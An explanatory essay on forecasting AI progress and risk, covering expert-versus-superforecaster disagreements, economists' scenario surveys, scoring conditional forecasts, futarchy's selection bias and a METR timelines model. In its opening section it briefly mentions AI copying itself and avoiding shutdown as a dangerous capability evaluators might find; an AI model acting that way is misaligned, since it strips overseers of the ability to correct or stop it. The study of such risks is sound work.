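The two groups' disagreement was also not mainly about the next few years. They searched for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their forecasts, usually ones with answers due by 2030. Learning the answer to one of the best would be expected to close the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics didn't find theoretical arguments for such dangers persuasive but said that a demonstration would move them. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak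 cruxes, though people often argue about them.

So, unlike Ana and Ben, these groups did not mostly disagree about something they would soon see. They even gave similar probabilities for the arrival of powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, and we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, then the risk *given* powerful AI is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, so whether powerful AI arrives explains none of the gap between them.

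Much more of the disagreement seems to come from different expectations about what happens next, and how fast. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The two groups gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or well-being. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

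The institute attributes some of the disagreement to general outlook, since the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. That explanation is harder to test. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and the groups differed in profession as well as in their view of the risk, so we can't tell which difference matters.

### What would count as evidence of faster progress?

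A smaller study examined an earlier step. In a 2025 pilot with the institute, METR asked 8 experts on forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

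Participants then imagined several possible test results. If evaluations showed AI systems doing better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median changed.

If one person held both of the superforecasters' figures, the law of total probability would limit the probability she gave to seeing such systems to 8/18, or 44%. So the superforecasters seem to have doubted both that AI would reach this level in time and that a threefold acceleration would follow if it did. METR concludes that watching whether AI can complete month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. That holds if AI succeeds, but the comparison omits what each group would forecast if it fell short.

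Participants would have learned little from results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, because many already expected AI to beat humans on it by 2027. An event that everyone expects has a low value of information, however impressive it is. A third condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, increased the disagreement. Under that condition, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

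The experts and superforecasters no longer agreed when METR asked about effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every outcome, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

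The groups may disagree partly because they again pictured different things. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split about that. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. But as in the adversarial collaboration, the groups come closer on AI's capabilities and stay far apart on its effects on the world.

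### Economists and the rapid scenario

In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues asked many more people about less extreme outcomes. The participants, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most tasks and can do years of research in months or days.

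These are the median forecasts for the US economy. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in February 2026.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | The same, given rapid progress | Participation, 2050 | The same, given rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
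| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even given rapid progress, no group's median forecast is close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed. The economists wrote that new technologies such as electricity had taken decades to raise productivity, and mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

Forecasters expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% if AI progress is slow, 4.2 percentage points higher than if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues convert the difference into roughly 10 million jobs lost to AI, but they acknowledge that this isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect.

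Some disagreements in the survey had little to do with forecasts. The public's expectations for growth and participation differed only modestly from the economists', but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues also used the scenarios to test a claim by Cunningham, who wrote in 2025 that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, economists who assume the same scenario should mostly agree.

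The test splits the variance of all the forecasts into four parts. Suppose there are two forecasters, Ana and Ben. Ana gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and expects 5% growth if it happens, while Ben gives it a 10% chance and expects 3% growth. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Within each scenario, both of their growth forecasts have a standard deviation of one percentage point.

1. Average the probabilities. The rapid scenario gets 20%.
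2. Average the growth forecasts in each scenario, giving each person weight in proportion to the probability she or he gave it. In the rapid scenario Ana counts three times as much as Ben, so the average is 4.5%. Otherwise it is 2%.
3. Measure how much the scenario matters. The averages are 2.5 points apart, and the variance this produces is 2.5² × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.00.
4. Divide that figure in two. The variance of the two probabilities (30% and 10%) is 0.01, and 2.5² × 0.01 is 0.06. This is the disagreement about *whether* rapid progress will happen. The other 0.94 is Ana's and Ben's own uncertainty about which scenario they will see.
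5. Measure the disagreement within each scenario. In the rapid one, Ana is 0.5 points above the average and Ben 1.5 below, for a weighted variance of 0.75. That scenario has a 20% chance, so it contributes 0.15. This is the disagreement about *what follows*. In the other scenario they agree.
6. Add each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, which is 1² or 1.00.

The total is 2.15. The real calculation needed some preparation, because participants gave a full range (10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) only for their unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each range and worked backwards to what each person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They dropped people whose answers made this impossible, between 11% and 21% of the economists depending on the question. The results for the economists were:

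| Source of variance | Ana and Ben | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 47% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what follows | 7% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 44% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about whether it will happen | 3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from the typical economist's own uncertainty about what will happen, even in a given scenario, rather than from disagreement between economists. Disagreement about AI's effects contributes far more than disagreement about its progress. In the growth forecasts for 2025–29, disagreement about effects has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with only about 0.08 for disagreement about the chance of rapid progress.

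The second figure is so small because the economists' differences over the probability of rapid progress have little effect on their growth forecasts. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 7% and 20%, and on average they thought it would add about one percentage point to growth. Two economists at either end of that range who agreed on everything else would therefore differ by just 0.13 points in their growth forecasts. The results were similar for the LEAP panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the probability in the main survey, but the growth forecasts were much the same.

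### Does the split put everything on the right side?

The calculation is biased against Cunningham's view in one respect. It treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about economic effects. The economists disagreed widely about this, with the middle half giving the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. However, their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 percentage points (2.0% and 2.6%). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the misclassified disagreement makes up about 2% of the total variance. Counting it as disagreement about progress would leave about 14% for economic effects, still several times the share for progress.

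The results for 2050 have a more serious problem because the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI by 2050, and the analysis counts all of that disagreement as disagreement about AI's effects. This may partly explain why the 2050 participation figure is as high as 39.7%, and it makes the near-term results the better test.

Karger and colleagues also note that two people who both assume rapid progress may have different machines in mind, because each scenario combines many abilities and the rapid one has no upper limit. They think the effect was small, because participants' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, with faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also concede that their sample may not include the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.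 Cunningham's claim could therefore be true of disagreements between those people and economists, even if it is false of disagreements among economists.

The lower end of the scale has caused a separate dispute, about LEAP. Its organisers used much the same scenarios, and in an earlier round the average expert put 28% on slow progress and 23% on rapid. One critic objected that even the slow scenario describes very capable AI, which can do much of the work of a software engineer, a research assistant or a travel agent. A respondent who expected less than that had no way to say so, and may have come to see the slow scenario as the least that could happen. (Detailed scenarios can also seem likelier than they are.)

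A defender of the survey, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that progress below the slow scenario would still match that scenario best, so respondents could choose it. He also argued that if experts had found the slow scenario too demanding, they would have given it more than 28%. The critic answered that a defender could have explained away any result, since an answer of 95% on slow progress would have seemed to prove that the wording hadn't misled experts. The critic is right that the answers alone can't show whether it did. To find out, the organisers would have to give some respondents a fourth option, for progress that falls short of all three scenarios, and compare their answers with those of the other respondents. The defender agreed that such an option might have been an improvement.

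LEAP's reply concerned a narrower point, which was how the report described its results. The question had asked what share of a future panel would pick each scenario as the *best match* for 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The two can differ widely. Someone who is sure that a fifth of the panel will pick "rapid" and the rest "moderate" should answer 20% for "rapid", even though she sees almost no chance that it will be the panel's top choice. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the question. A LEAP author accepted that the report should have included the words "best matching" and promised to correct it.

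## How can a conditional forecast be tested?

Suppose an expert forecasts a milestone with and without a national AI project. At most one of these forecasts can be checked against what happens, because if a government starts the project, nobody will see what would have happened without it. People usually want to know the difference between the two forecasts, but nobody can check that difference in a single case.

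A forecast for a magic change can never be checked against a result, and a forecast with a realistic condition can take a very long time to check. The forecasting website Metaculus hosts four pairs of conditional questions from the study of extinction risk by McCaslin and colleagues, and the series doesn't close until July 2100.

### Scoring the branch that happens

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined conditional probability through a called-off bet. The forecaster pays x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone arrives by 2035, but if no government starts a project, the bet is called off and she gets her money back. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a project and an 18% chance to a project followed by the milestone. The ticket pays her 18 cents on average, and she pays for it without a refund 30% of the time, so she breaks even when 0.30x = 0.18. Then x is 60 cents,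 so P(A|B), her probability of the milestone given a project, is 60%.

Scoring can work the same way. The quadratic score, or Brier score, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. These are the penalties for someone who says 60% with a project and 30% without one:

| What happens | Penalty on the 60% | Penalty on the 30% |
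|---|---|---|
| Project, then milestone | 0.16 | No score |
| Project, no milestone | 0.36 | No score |
| No project, milestone anyway | No score | 0.49 |
| No project, no milestone | No score | 0.09 |

If she believes the probability is p and reports f, her expected penalty when a project starts is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is smallest when f = p, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. Scoring the forecast only if a project starts multiplies the expression by the chance that one starts, which doesn't change the best f.

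Scoring a forecast only when its condition occurs weakens the incentive to be accurate. If a forecaster reports 40% when she believes 60%, she raises her expected penalty by 0.04 when the condition is certain, but by only 0.0008 when it has a 2% chance. She therefore has little reason to think hard about unlikely conditions. Scores also accumulate slowly. If each condition has a 10% chance, a tournament with 200 conditional questions will produce about 20 scores, and most of each score is luck. Even a forecaster who is exactly right to say 60% gets an average penalty of 0.24.

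### Can a score test a causal claim?

A called-off score rewards people for answering the indicative question. In the earlier example with investors, the milestone had a 56% chance if we learned that computing power had risen tenfold, but a 45% chance if somebody raised it from outside. A policymaker needs the 45% figure, but a forecaster who gives it will on average be penalized about 0.01 more than one who says 56%.

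Scores also cannot distinguish between two people who report the same two numbers but disagree about how much of the gap between the numbers is causal, because both people will get the same score whatever happens.

Scores can test a causal claim if something unrelated to the outcome determines whether the condition holds. In a field experiment, researchers assign the treatment randomly, so learning who received it is no evidence about anything else. They can then compare people's predictions with the measured effect, as Ahrenshop and colleagues did. An AI company could give extra chips to randomly chosen research teams and score its staff's predictions of the results. But the effect on one team may differ from the effect on the whole field, and nobody can randomly assign national AI projects.

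### Markets that advise on decisions

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as a probability. The economist Robin Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to make such a market conditional, using the example of whether moving troops would lead to war.

A bank sells a set of four tickets for $1, one for each combination of war or no war and troops moving or staying. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one ticket will pay $1. Traders can then exchange "war and troops move" tickets for "troops move" tickets, which pay if the troops move, with or without war. If 100 "war and troops move" tickets trade for 20 "troops move" tickets, traders estimate a 20% chance of war if the troops move. If the troops stay, both kinds of ticket are worthless, so the exchange works like a called-off bet. A similar exchange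 gives traders' estimate of the chance of war if the troops stay, and a general could compare the two estimates.

In 1999, Hanson had proposed using such prices to advise decision makers. He later proposed futarchy, a form of government based on them. Voters would decide what counts as national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy whenever market prices implied that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

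Several critics have objected that these prices are conditional probabilities, so they mix the effect of a decision with whatever else the decision reveals. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) was an early statement of the problem. The best-known version is *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), a post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight.

Traders can expect a company's share price to be lower if the chair dismisses the chief executive, even when they think the dismissal itself would raise it. For example, they may think a replacement would do slightly better, but have also heard a rumour that the chair hates the chief executive and wants to ruin him. A dismissal would suggest that the rumour is true and that the chair might go on to damage the company.

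### Does it help to follow the market?

If the company promises to follow the prices, the chair's motives no longer matter. Dynomight argues that the prices would still be wrong, because a trader has to allow for what other traders may find out.

Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so the overall chance is 40%. A ticket pays $1 for heads, but a machine scans the coin first, and the buyer gets a refund unless heads is more likely than tails. The bet then goes ahead only if the chance of heads is 60%, so the ticket is worth 60 cents. A well-informed market acts like a less accurate version of this scanner.

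This can even rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If others discover it always lands heads, they will bid up its price and she will win. If they discover it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

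Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can solve the problem as long as the organiser refunds bets when the closing price is too low. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when bets go ahead and disagree only about the cases that end in refunds. Any payout rule gives them the same expected return, so they should bid the same amount, even though they disagree about the coin's overall chance of heads.

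Bolton Bailey then ran the trick-coin example as a real pair of markets. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although everybody knew that A was more likely to land heads. Bailey revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the markets closed, and by the close the prices reflected the true chances.

Dynomight replied with a design in which the bias could last until the end. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets at once, a 2 reveals coin B's nature, and any other number changes nothing. The closing and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the markets close first, the organiser flips whichever coin traders already prefer. If traders prefer coin B, bets on it always go ahead when the markets close first and go ahead 59% of the time after a reveal, which averages 79.5%. Those bets win in 59% of all cases, so a ticket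 on coin B is worth 0.59/0.795, or 74 cents, against 60 cents for coin A.

So if the markets close before the reveal, the organiser flips the worse coin. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But by the same calculation, coin B would still sell for more than coin A, at 62 cents, even if it had only a 45% chance of landing heads.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both designs produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information that comes out after traders set the price but before someone makes the decision. He had already listed this "decision selection bias" as a problem in his 2002 slides, and he thinks practical markets can avoid it.

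One remedy is to allow trading by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and to announce the decision's timing shortly beforehand, so that prices already reflect what the decision maker knows. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In the version with the daily draw, traders would choose each day between coin A, coin B and waiting.

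In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson constructs a case where the bias would lead a board to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he finds that such reversals are rare when he varies how the two possible share prices are related. He also suggests that a government using futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to apply only to the random rejections. It seems that they would, because if the market favours 20 of 100 proposals and the government randomly rejects one of those, 80 of the 81 rejected proposals would have been rejected anyway.

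Hanson's remedies suit an organisation that controls both the decision and its timing. They would be hard to apply to a market on whether a national AI project would bring a milestone forward, because officials would decide on the project over several years, using information that traders don't have. Hanson warns against this situation. The prices could still help someone planning for such a project, and Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices like observational statistics.

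### Paying for the option nobody chose

An expert who can influence the decision has a further reason to misreport. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in whichever of solar or wind power the final forecast favours. The previous forecast gave solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. Her pay depends on how much she improves the forecast for the option the company chooses, as measured by a version of the quadratic score in which higher is better.

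If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she left that forecast unchanged. If she instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an average of 2/9. She makes money by steering the company to the option she thinks is worse. Othman and Sandholm had pointed out this problem in 2010.

Chen and colleagues repair it with a lottery. The company gives every option some chance of being its choice, then divides the expert's score by the chance that the chosen option had. If the favourite has a 95% chance and the other option 5%, a score on the unlikely option counts twenty times over. On average, each forecast then matters as much as if the company had been certain to choose that option. The expert's expected earnings become:

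| What she reports | Company always picks the favourite | 95/5 lottery with weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Her honest beliefs | 0 | 0.22 |
| Wind has no chance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

She no longer gains by lying, because there is now a 5% chance that the company will choose wind and penalise her heavily for the lie. Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked are worth more.

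They also prove that a market can't give every expert this incentive unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company never chooses, they expect the same pay for any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them honest. Dynomight's proof uses much the same idea. The repair assumes that experts care only about their pay for the current forecast, so an expert with shares in a wind company might still lie.

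### What the lottery costs

The company must sometimes choose an option that it expects to be worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for whoever runs the market. If an option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, the company has to multiply the score by a thousand when it chooses that option.

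Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version with ordinary tickets, which have the advantage that traders pay for their possible losses in advance. Tickets are not refunded. If an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, a ticket for it pays $20 if the company chooses it and the predicted outcome occurs. If the outcome has a 40% chance under that option, the ticket is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $20, or 40 cents, just as in an ordinary prediction market. The average payments are right, but a trader who is correct about an unlikely option will usually lose her stake.

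An organisation can use a lottery to choose between two advertisements with little loss. But it is hard to imagine a government starting or cancelling a national AI project because of a random draw, and traders would have to believe that it would. An organisation that only needs a decision can instead ask one expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that it can reward the expert for recommending the option the organisation would prefer, without any lottery, but it won't get an honest forecast for each option.

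### Worlds that can be rerun

A simulation removes the basic difficulty because the organiser can run both branches. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, based its FOCUS programme ("Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings") on this idea. Intelligence Community News reported that the programme was due to start in July 2018.

Intelligence analysts often draw lessons from history by asking what would have happened if someone had acted differently. IARPA wanted to find out which methods make such answers more accurate, so it had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Under the 2017 plan, forecasters would read reports of Civilization V games between computer players and predict how a game would have gone after some change. The organisers would then rerun the game with that change to score the predictions.

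Few results from FOCUS seem to be public. One is a conference poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about one of five simulations. The simulations included the board game Stratego and a traffic model, but not Civilization. Each person studied the background, built a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast, then discussed it with the team and revised it.

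The researchers compared ways of combining the three people's answers. The best method included everyone's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones, and reduced the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what actually happened in the simulation made the score worse by 0.0019. If that result held up, it would suggest that people's ordinary forecasting records are a poor way to identify good counterfactual forecasters. But the differences are tiny, and the poster doesn't include margins of error or the teams' overall accuracy.

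Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. Scoring forecasts against true probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did in their simulated games and epidemics, removes much of the luck from the scores. If the true probability is 30%, a perfect forecast gets an average penalty of 0.21 when scored against a single outcome, but no penalty when scored against the true probability. But when the true probability is estimated by replaying a simulation, few replays meet a rare condition. If a fact holds in only 100 of 1,000 replays, an estimate of 30% from those 100 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Interventions don't have this problem, because researchers can impose them on every replay.

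None of the 24 models in the strategy game beat a crude method that ignored the revealed fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games. That method's average penalty was 0.064, and the models averaged 0.119. Some of the models' error was unavoidable, because they had only a written report and the true probabilities depend on the full state of the game. But the epidemic results suggest that they could have done better with the information they had. When there was no vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a textbook equation that used only the report.

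Lee and colleagues included a placebo in an earlier version of the benchmark, from June 2026. Adding a conditional phrase that changed nothing barely changed the average penalty of one model, Claude Opus 4.5 (0.165 with the phrase and 0.169 without it). The penalty rose to 0.360 when the condition was that a civilisation had become a republic. The model was evidently responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if", though the questions may also have been harder in the changed world. A survey of experts could use the same check by asking some of them to assume something irrelevant. The June version also had a pilot with ten people, but they answered no conditional questions, and their average forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

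Models' skill in a simulation may not carry over to reality, but their tendency to underestimate long-range outcomes did. In long-range forecasts of the strategy game, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. When the researchers tested models on real measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, the number of cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

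### Tests that need no outcome

Another approach is to check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. The law of total probability gives one such test, as in the interview about a national project, but it works only for conditions that could really occur.

Other tests also work for magic changes. For any amount of computing power, the probability of a milestone by 2040 must be at least as high as the probability by 2035. An expert who says the milestone would come later with a hundred times the chips than with ten times should be able to explain why, although the laws of probability don't rule it out. Equivalent questions should also get equivalent answers, whether the interviewer asks for a date or a probability.

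People often fail these tests, including Moskowitz and Sarin's participants and some of the economists in Karger and colleagues' study. AI researchers asked for probabilities gave much later dates than those asked for years, but because different researchers answered each form, this shows an inconsistency only in the group.

De Finetti's bets can measure how serious a contradiction is. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 at these prices: 30 cents for "a project starts", 18 cents for "a project starts and the milestone arrives", and 70 cents for a bet on the milestone that is called off and refunded if no project starts. To match the other two, the last price should be 60 cents. A trader sells her one called-off bet and seven-tenths of a "project" ticket, and buys one ticket for both events. He collects 73 cents overall and pays out 70 cents whatever happens, so he makes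 3 cents. If a project starts, he owes her 70 cents on the "project" ticket, and his other two tickets cancel out. If no project starts, he refunds the 70 cents she paid for the called-off bet.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this guaranteed profit to score language models on ten coherence tests. They counted a violation when the profit was at least as large as the profit available from a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. They took questions from prediction websites and news articles, and measured how closely each test's results correlated with the models' accuracy on questions with known outcomes. Each cell below gives the result for website questions first, then for news questions. A correlation near 1 means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

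| Test | Violations by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation with error across forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |

The tests that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but the law of total probability predicted it poorly. On another measure of inconsistency, the law's correlations were 0.77 and 0.06. The strong correlations may arise partly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. The sample was small, and these models are now old. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions by July 2026.

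Developers can also design tools to produce coherent forecasts. FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts by language models, has its tool forecast both branches together to keep them consistent. The tool handles choices the user controls separately, as causal questions. Forecasts from such a tool should pass more coherence tests, but passing wouldn't be evidence that they are right.

### Coherent and wrong

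Paleka and colleagues tried to make a model more accurate by making it more coherent. They asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, worked out which consistent set of probabilities a bettor would use to exploit contradictions in its answers, and used those probabilities as its new forecasts. The model became more coherent on the tests used for the correction, but it didn't reliably become more coherent on other tests or more accurate.

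A forecaster can easily be coherent without knowing anything about the subject. If she answers 50% to every question, she satisfies the law of total probability, gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, and never changes her answer when the wording changes.

Two coherent forecasters can even disagree about whether an assumption makes an outcome more or less likely. Suppose both give a national project a 30% chance. One gives the milestone a 60% chance with a project and 30% without, for an overall forecast of 39%. The other gives it 30% with a project and 60% without, for an overall forecast of 51%.

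The law of total probability barely constrains a forecast that assumes an unlikely condition. If a hundredfold rise in computing power has a 2% chance, changing the forecast given that rise from 10% to 90% moves the overall forecast by only 1.6 percentage points, less than the amount by which most people round their forecasts.

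## How do timeline models measure the effect of one input?

A computer model of AI progress calculates a date from a set of numbers, such as the growth rate of computing power and the difficulty of finding better algorithms. Sensitivity analysis means rerunning the model with different numbers, such as ten times the computing power, to see how far the date moves.

### One change at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to a best guess, change one of them and see how far the date moves. Analysts call this one-at-a-time analysis. If the change is very small, dividing the shift in the date by the change in the input gives a derivative. Using percentage changes for both gives an elasticity instead.

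Derivatives estimate the effects of large changes poorly. In the fixed-requirement model, a 1% increase in the growth rate shortens a ten-year wait by about 1%, so the elasticity is −1. If the growth rate halves, extending the same slope gives a delay of five years, but the delay in the model is ten.

A bigger problem arises when one input changes the effect of another. Suppose a milestone is 20 years away, unless chips become plentiful *and* somebody invents an algorithm that needs them. These are the waits in years:

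| | No new algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip supply | 20 | 20 |
| Plentiful chips | 20 | 5 |

If an analyst starts from ordinary supply and no new algorithm, changing either input alone leaves the wait at 20 years, so neither seems to matter. If an analyst starts with both inputs changed, reversing either one adds 15 years to the wait. Both calculations are correct, but each measures the inputs' effects from only one starting point.

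### Letting every input vary

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol devised a measure that doesn't depend on a starting point. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model many times with random draws, and works out how much of the variance in the results each input accounts for.

Suppose plentiful chips and the new algorithm each have a 50% chance, independently of each other. The average wait is then 16.25 years, with a variance of 42.2. Someone who learns that chips will be plentiful should expect to wait 12.5 years, and someone who learns that they won't should expect 20. The variance of those two forecasts is 14.1, a third of the total. That third is the first-order Sobol index for chips. In general, for an outcome Y and an input X_i,

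S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

The term in square brackets is a conditional forecast, so the index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value. The algorithm's index is also a third, and the interaction between the two inputs accounts for the remaining third. A total-effect index includes an input's interactions, so here it is two-thirds for each input.

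A common method for estimating both indices for k inputs requires k + 2 batches of runs. With 1,000 runs per batch, a model with eight inputs needs 10,000 runs and one with 33 needs 35,000. The variance splits cleanly only if the inputs are independent. If some runs never reach the milestone, the variance is infinite, but the analyst can instead use whether the milestone arrives by a given year as the output.

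A Sobol index depends on both how much an input affects the forecast and how unsure the analyst is about that input. If she were certain that chips would be plentiful, the index for chip supply would be zero, even though losing the chips could delay the forecast date by 15 years. The index is useful for deciding what to research next. Multiplying only computing power by ten, at many settings of the other inputs, is a better way to measure the effect of that change.

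### A model with eight parameters

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa set out a model small enough to follow by hand, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (log(C × S) − log E)))

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it is improving. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As AI takes over tasks, more people can work on each of those that remain. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

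In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, and E is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks. The share rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, and v sets how steep the curve is. Kwa took his values from other models and from asking around, and he calls them educated guesses:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
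| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 12–35% |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. (The note gives both "mid" and "late" 2032.) A rough calculation gives a date about a year earlier, in the autumn of 2031. With the middle value of each range, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about 2 million times as much effective compute. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6) in January 2026, and at that rate a 2-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years. The model's date is later mainly because computing power and staff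 grow more slowly after 2029.

To test the model's sensitivity, Kwa fixed one parameter at a series of values, drew the others at random from their ranges, and plotted the median date. Because the other parameters vary, the results don't depend on a single baseline. This is close to the conditional forecast in Sobol's formula, but with a median instead of an average. Diminishing returns and the slowness of automation had the largest effects, while the other parameters had modest effects.

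When the slowness of automation (1/v) goes from 1.5 to 4.2, the required growth in effective compute goes from about 2,000-fold to 2 billion-fold. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the time needed rises from 3.0 to 8.4 years.

Diminishing returns, measured by β, affect how fast software efficiency grows. If research output grows 2.4-fold a year, roughly its starting rate with middle parameter values, software efficiency eventually grows by a factor of 2.4^(1/β) a year. That is 2.4-fold if β is 1 and about 18-fold if β is 0.3.

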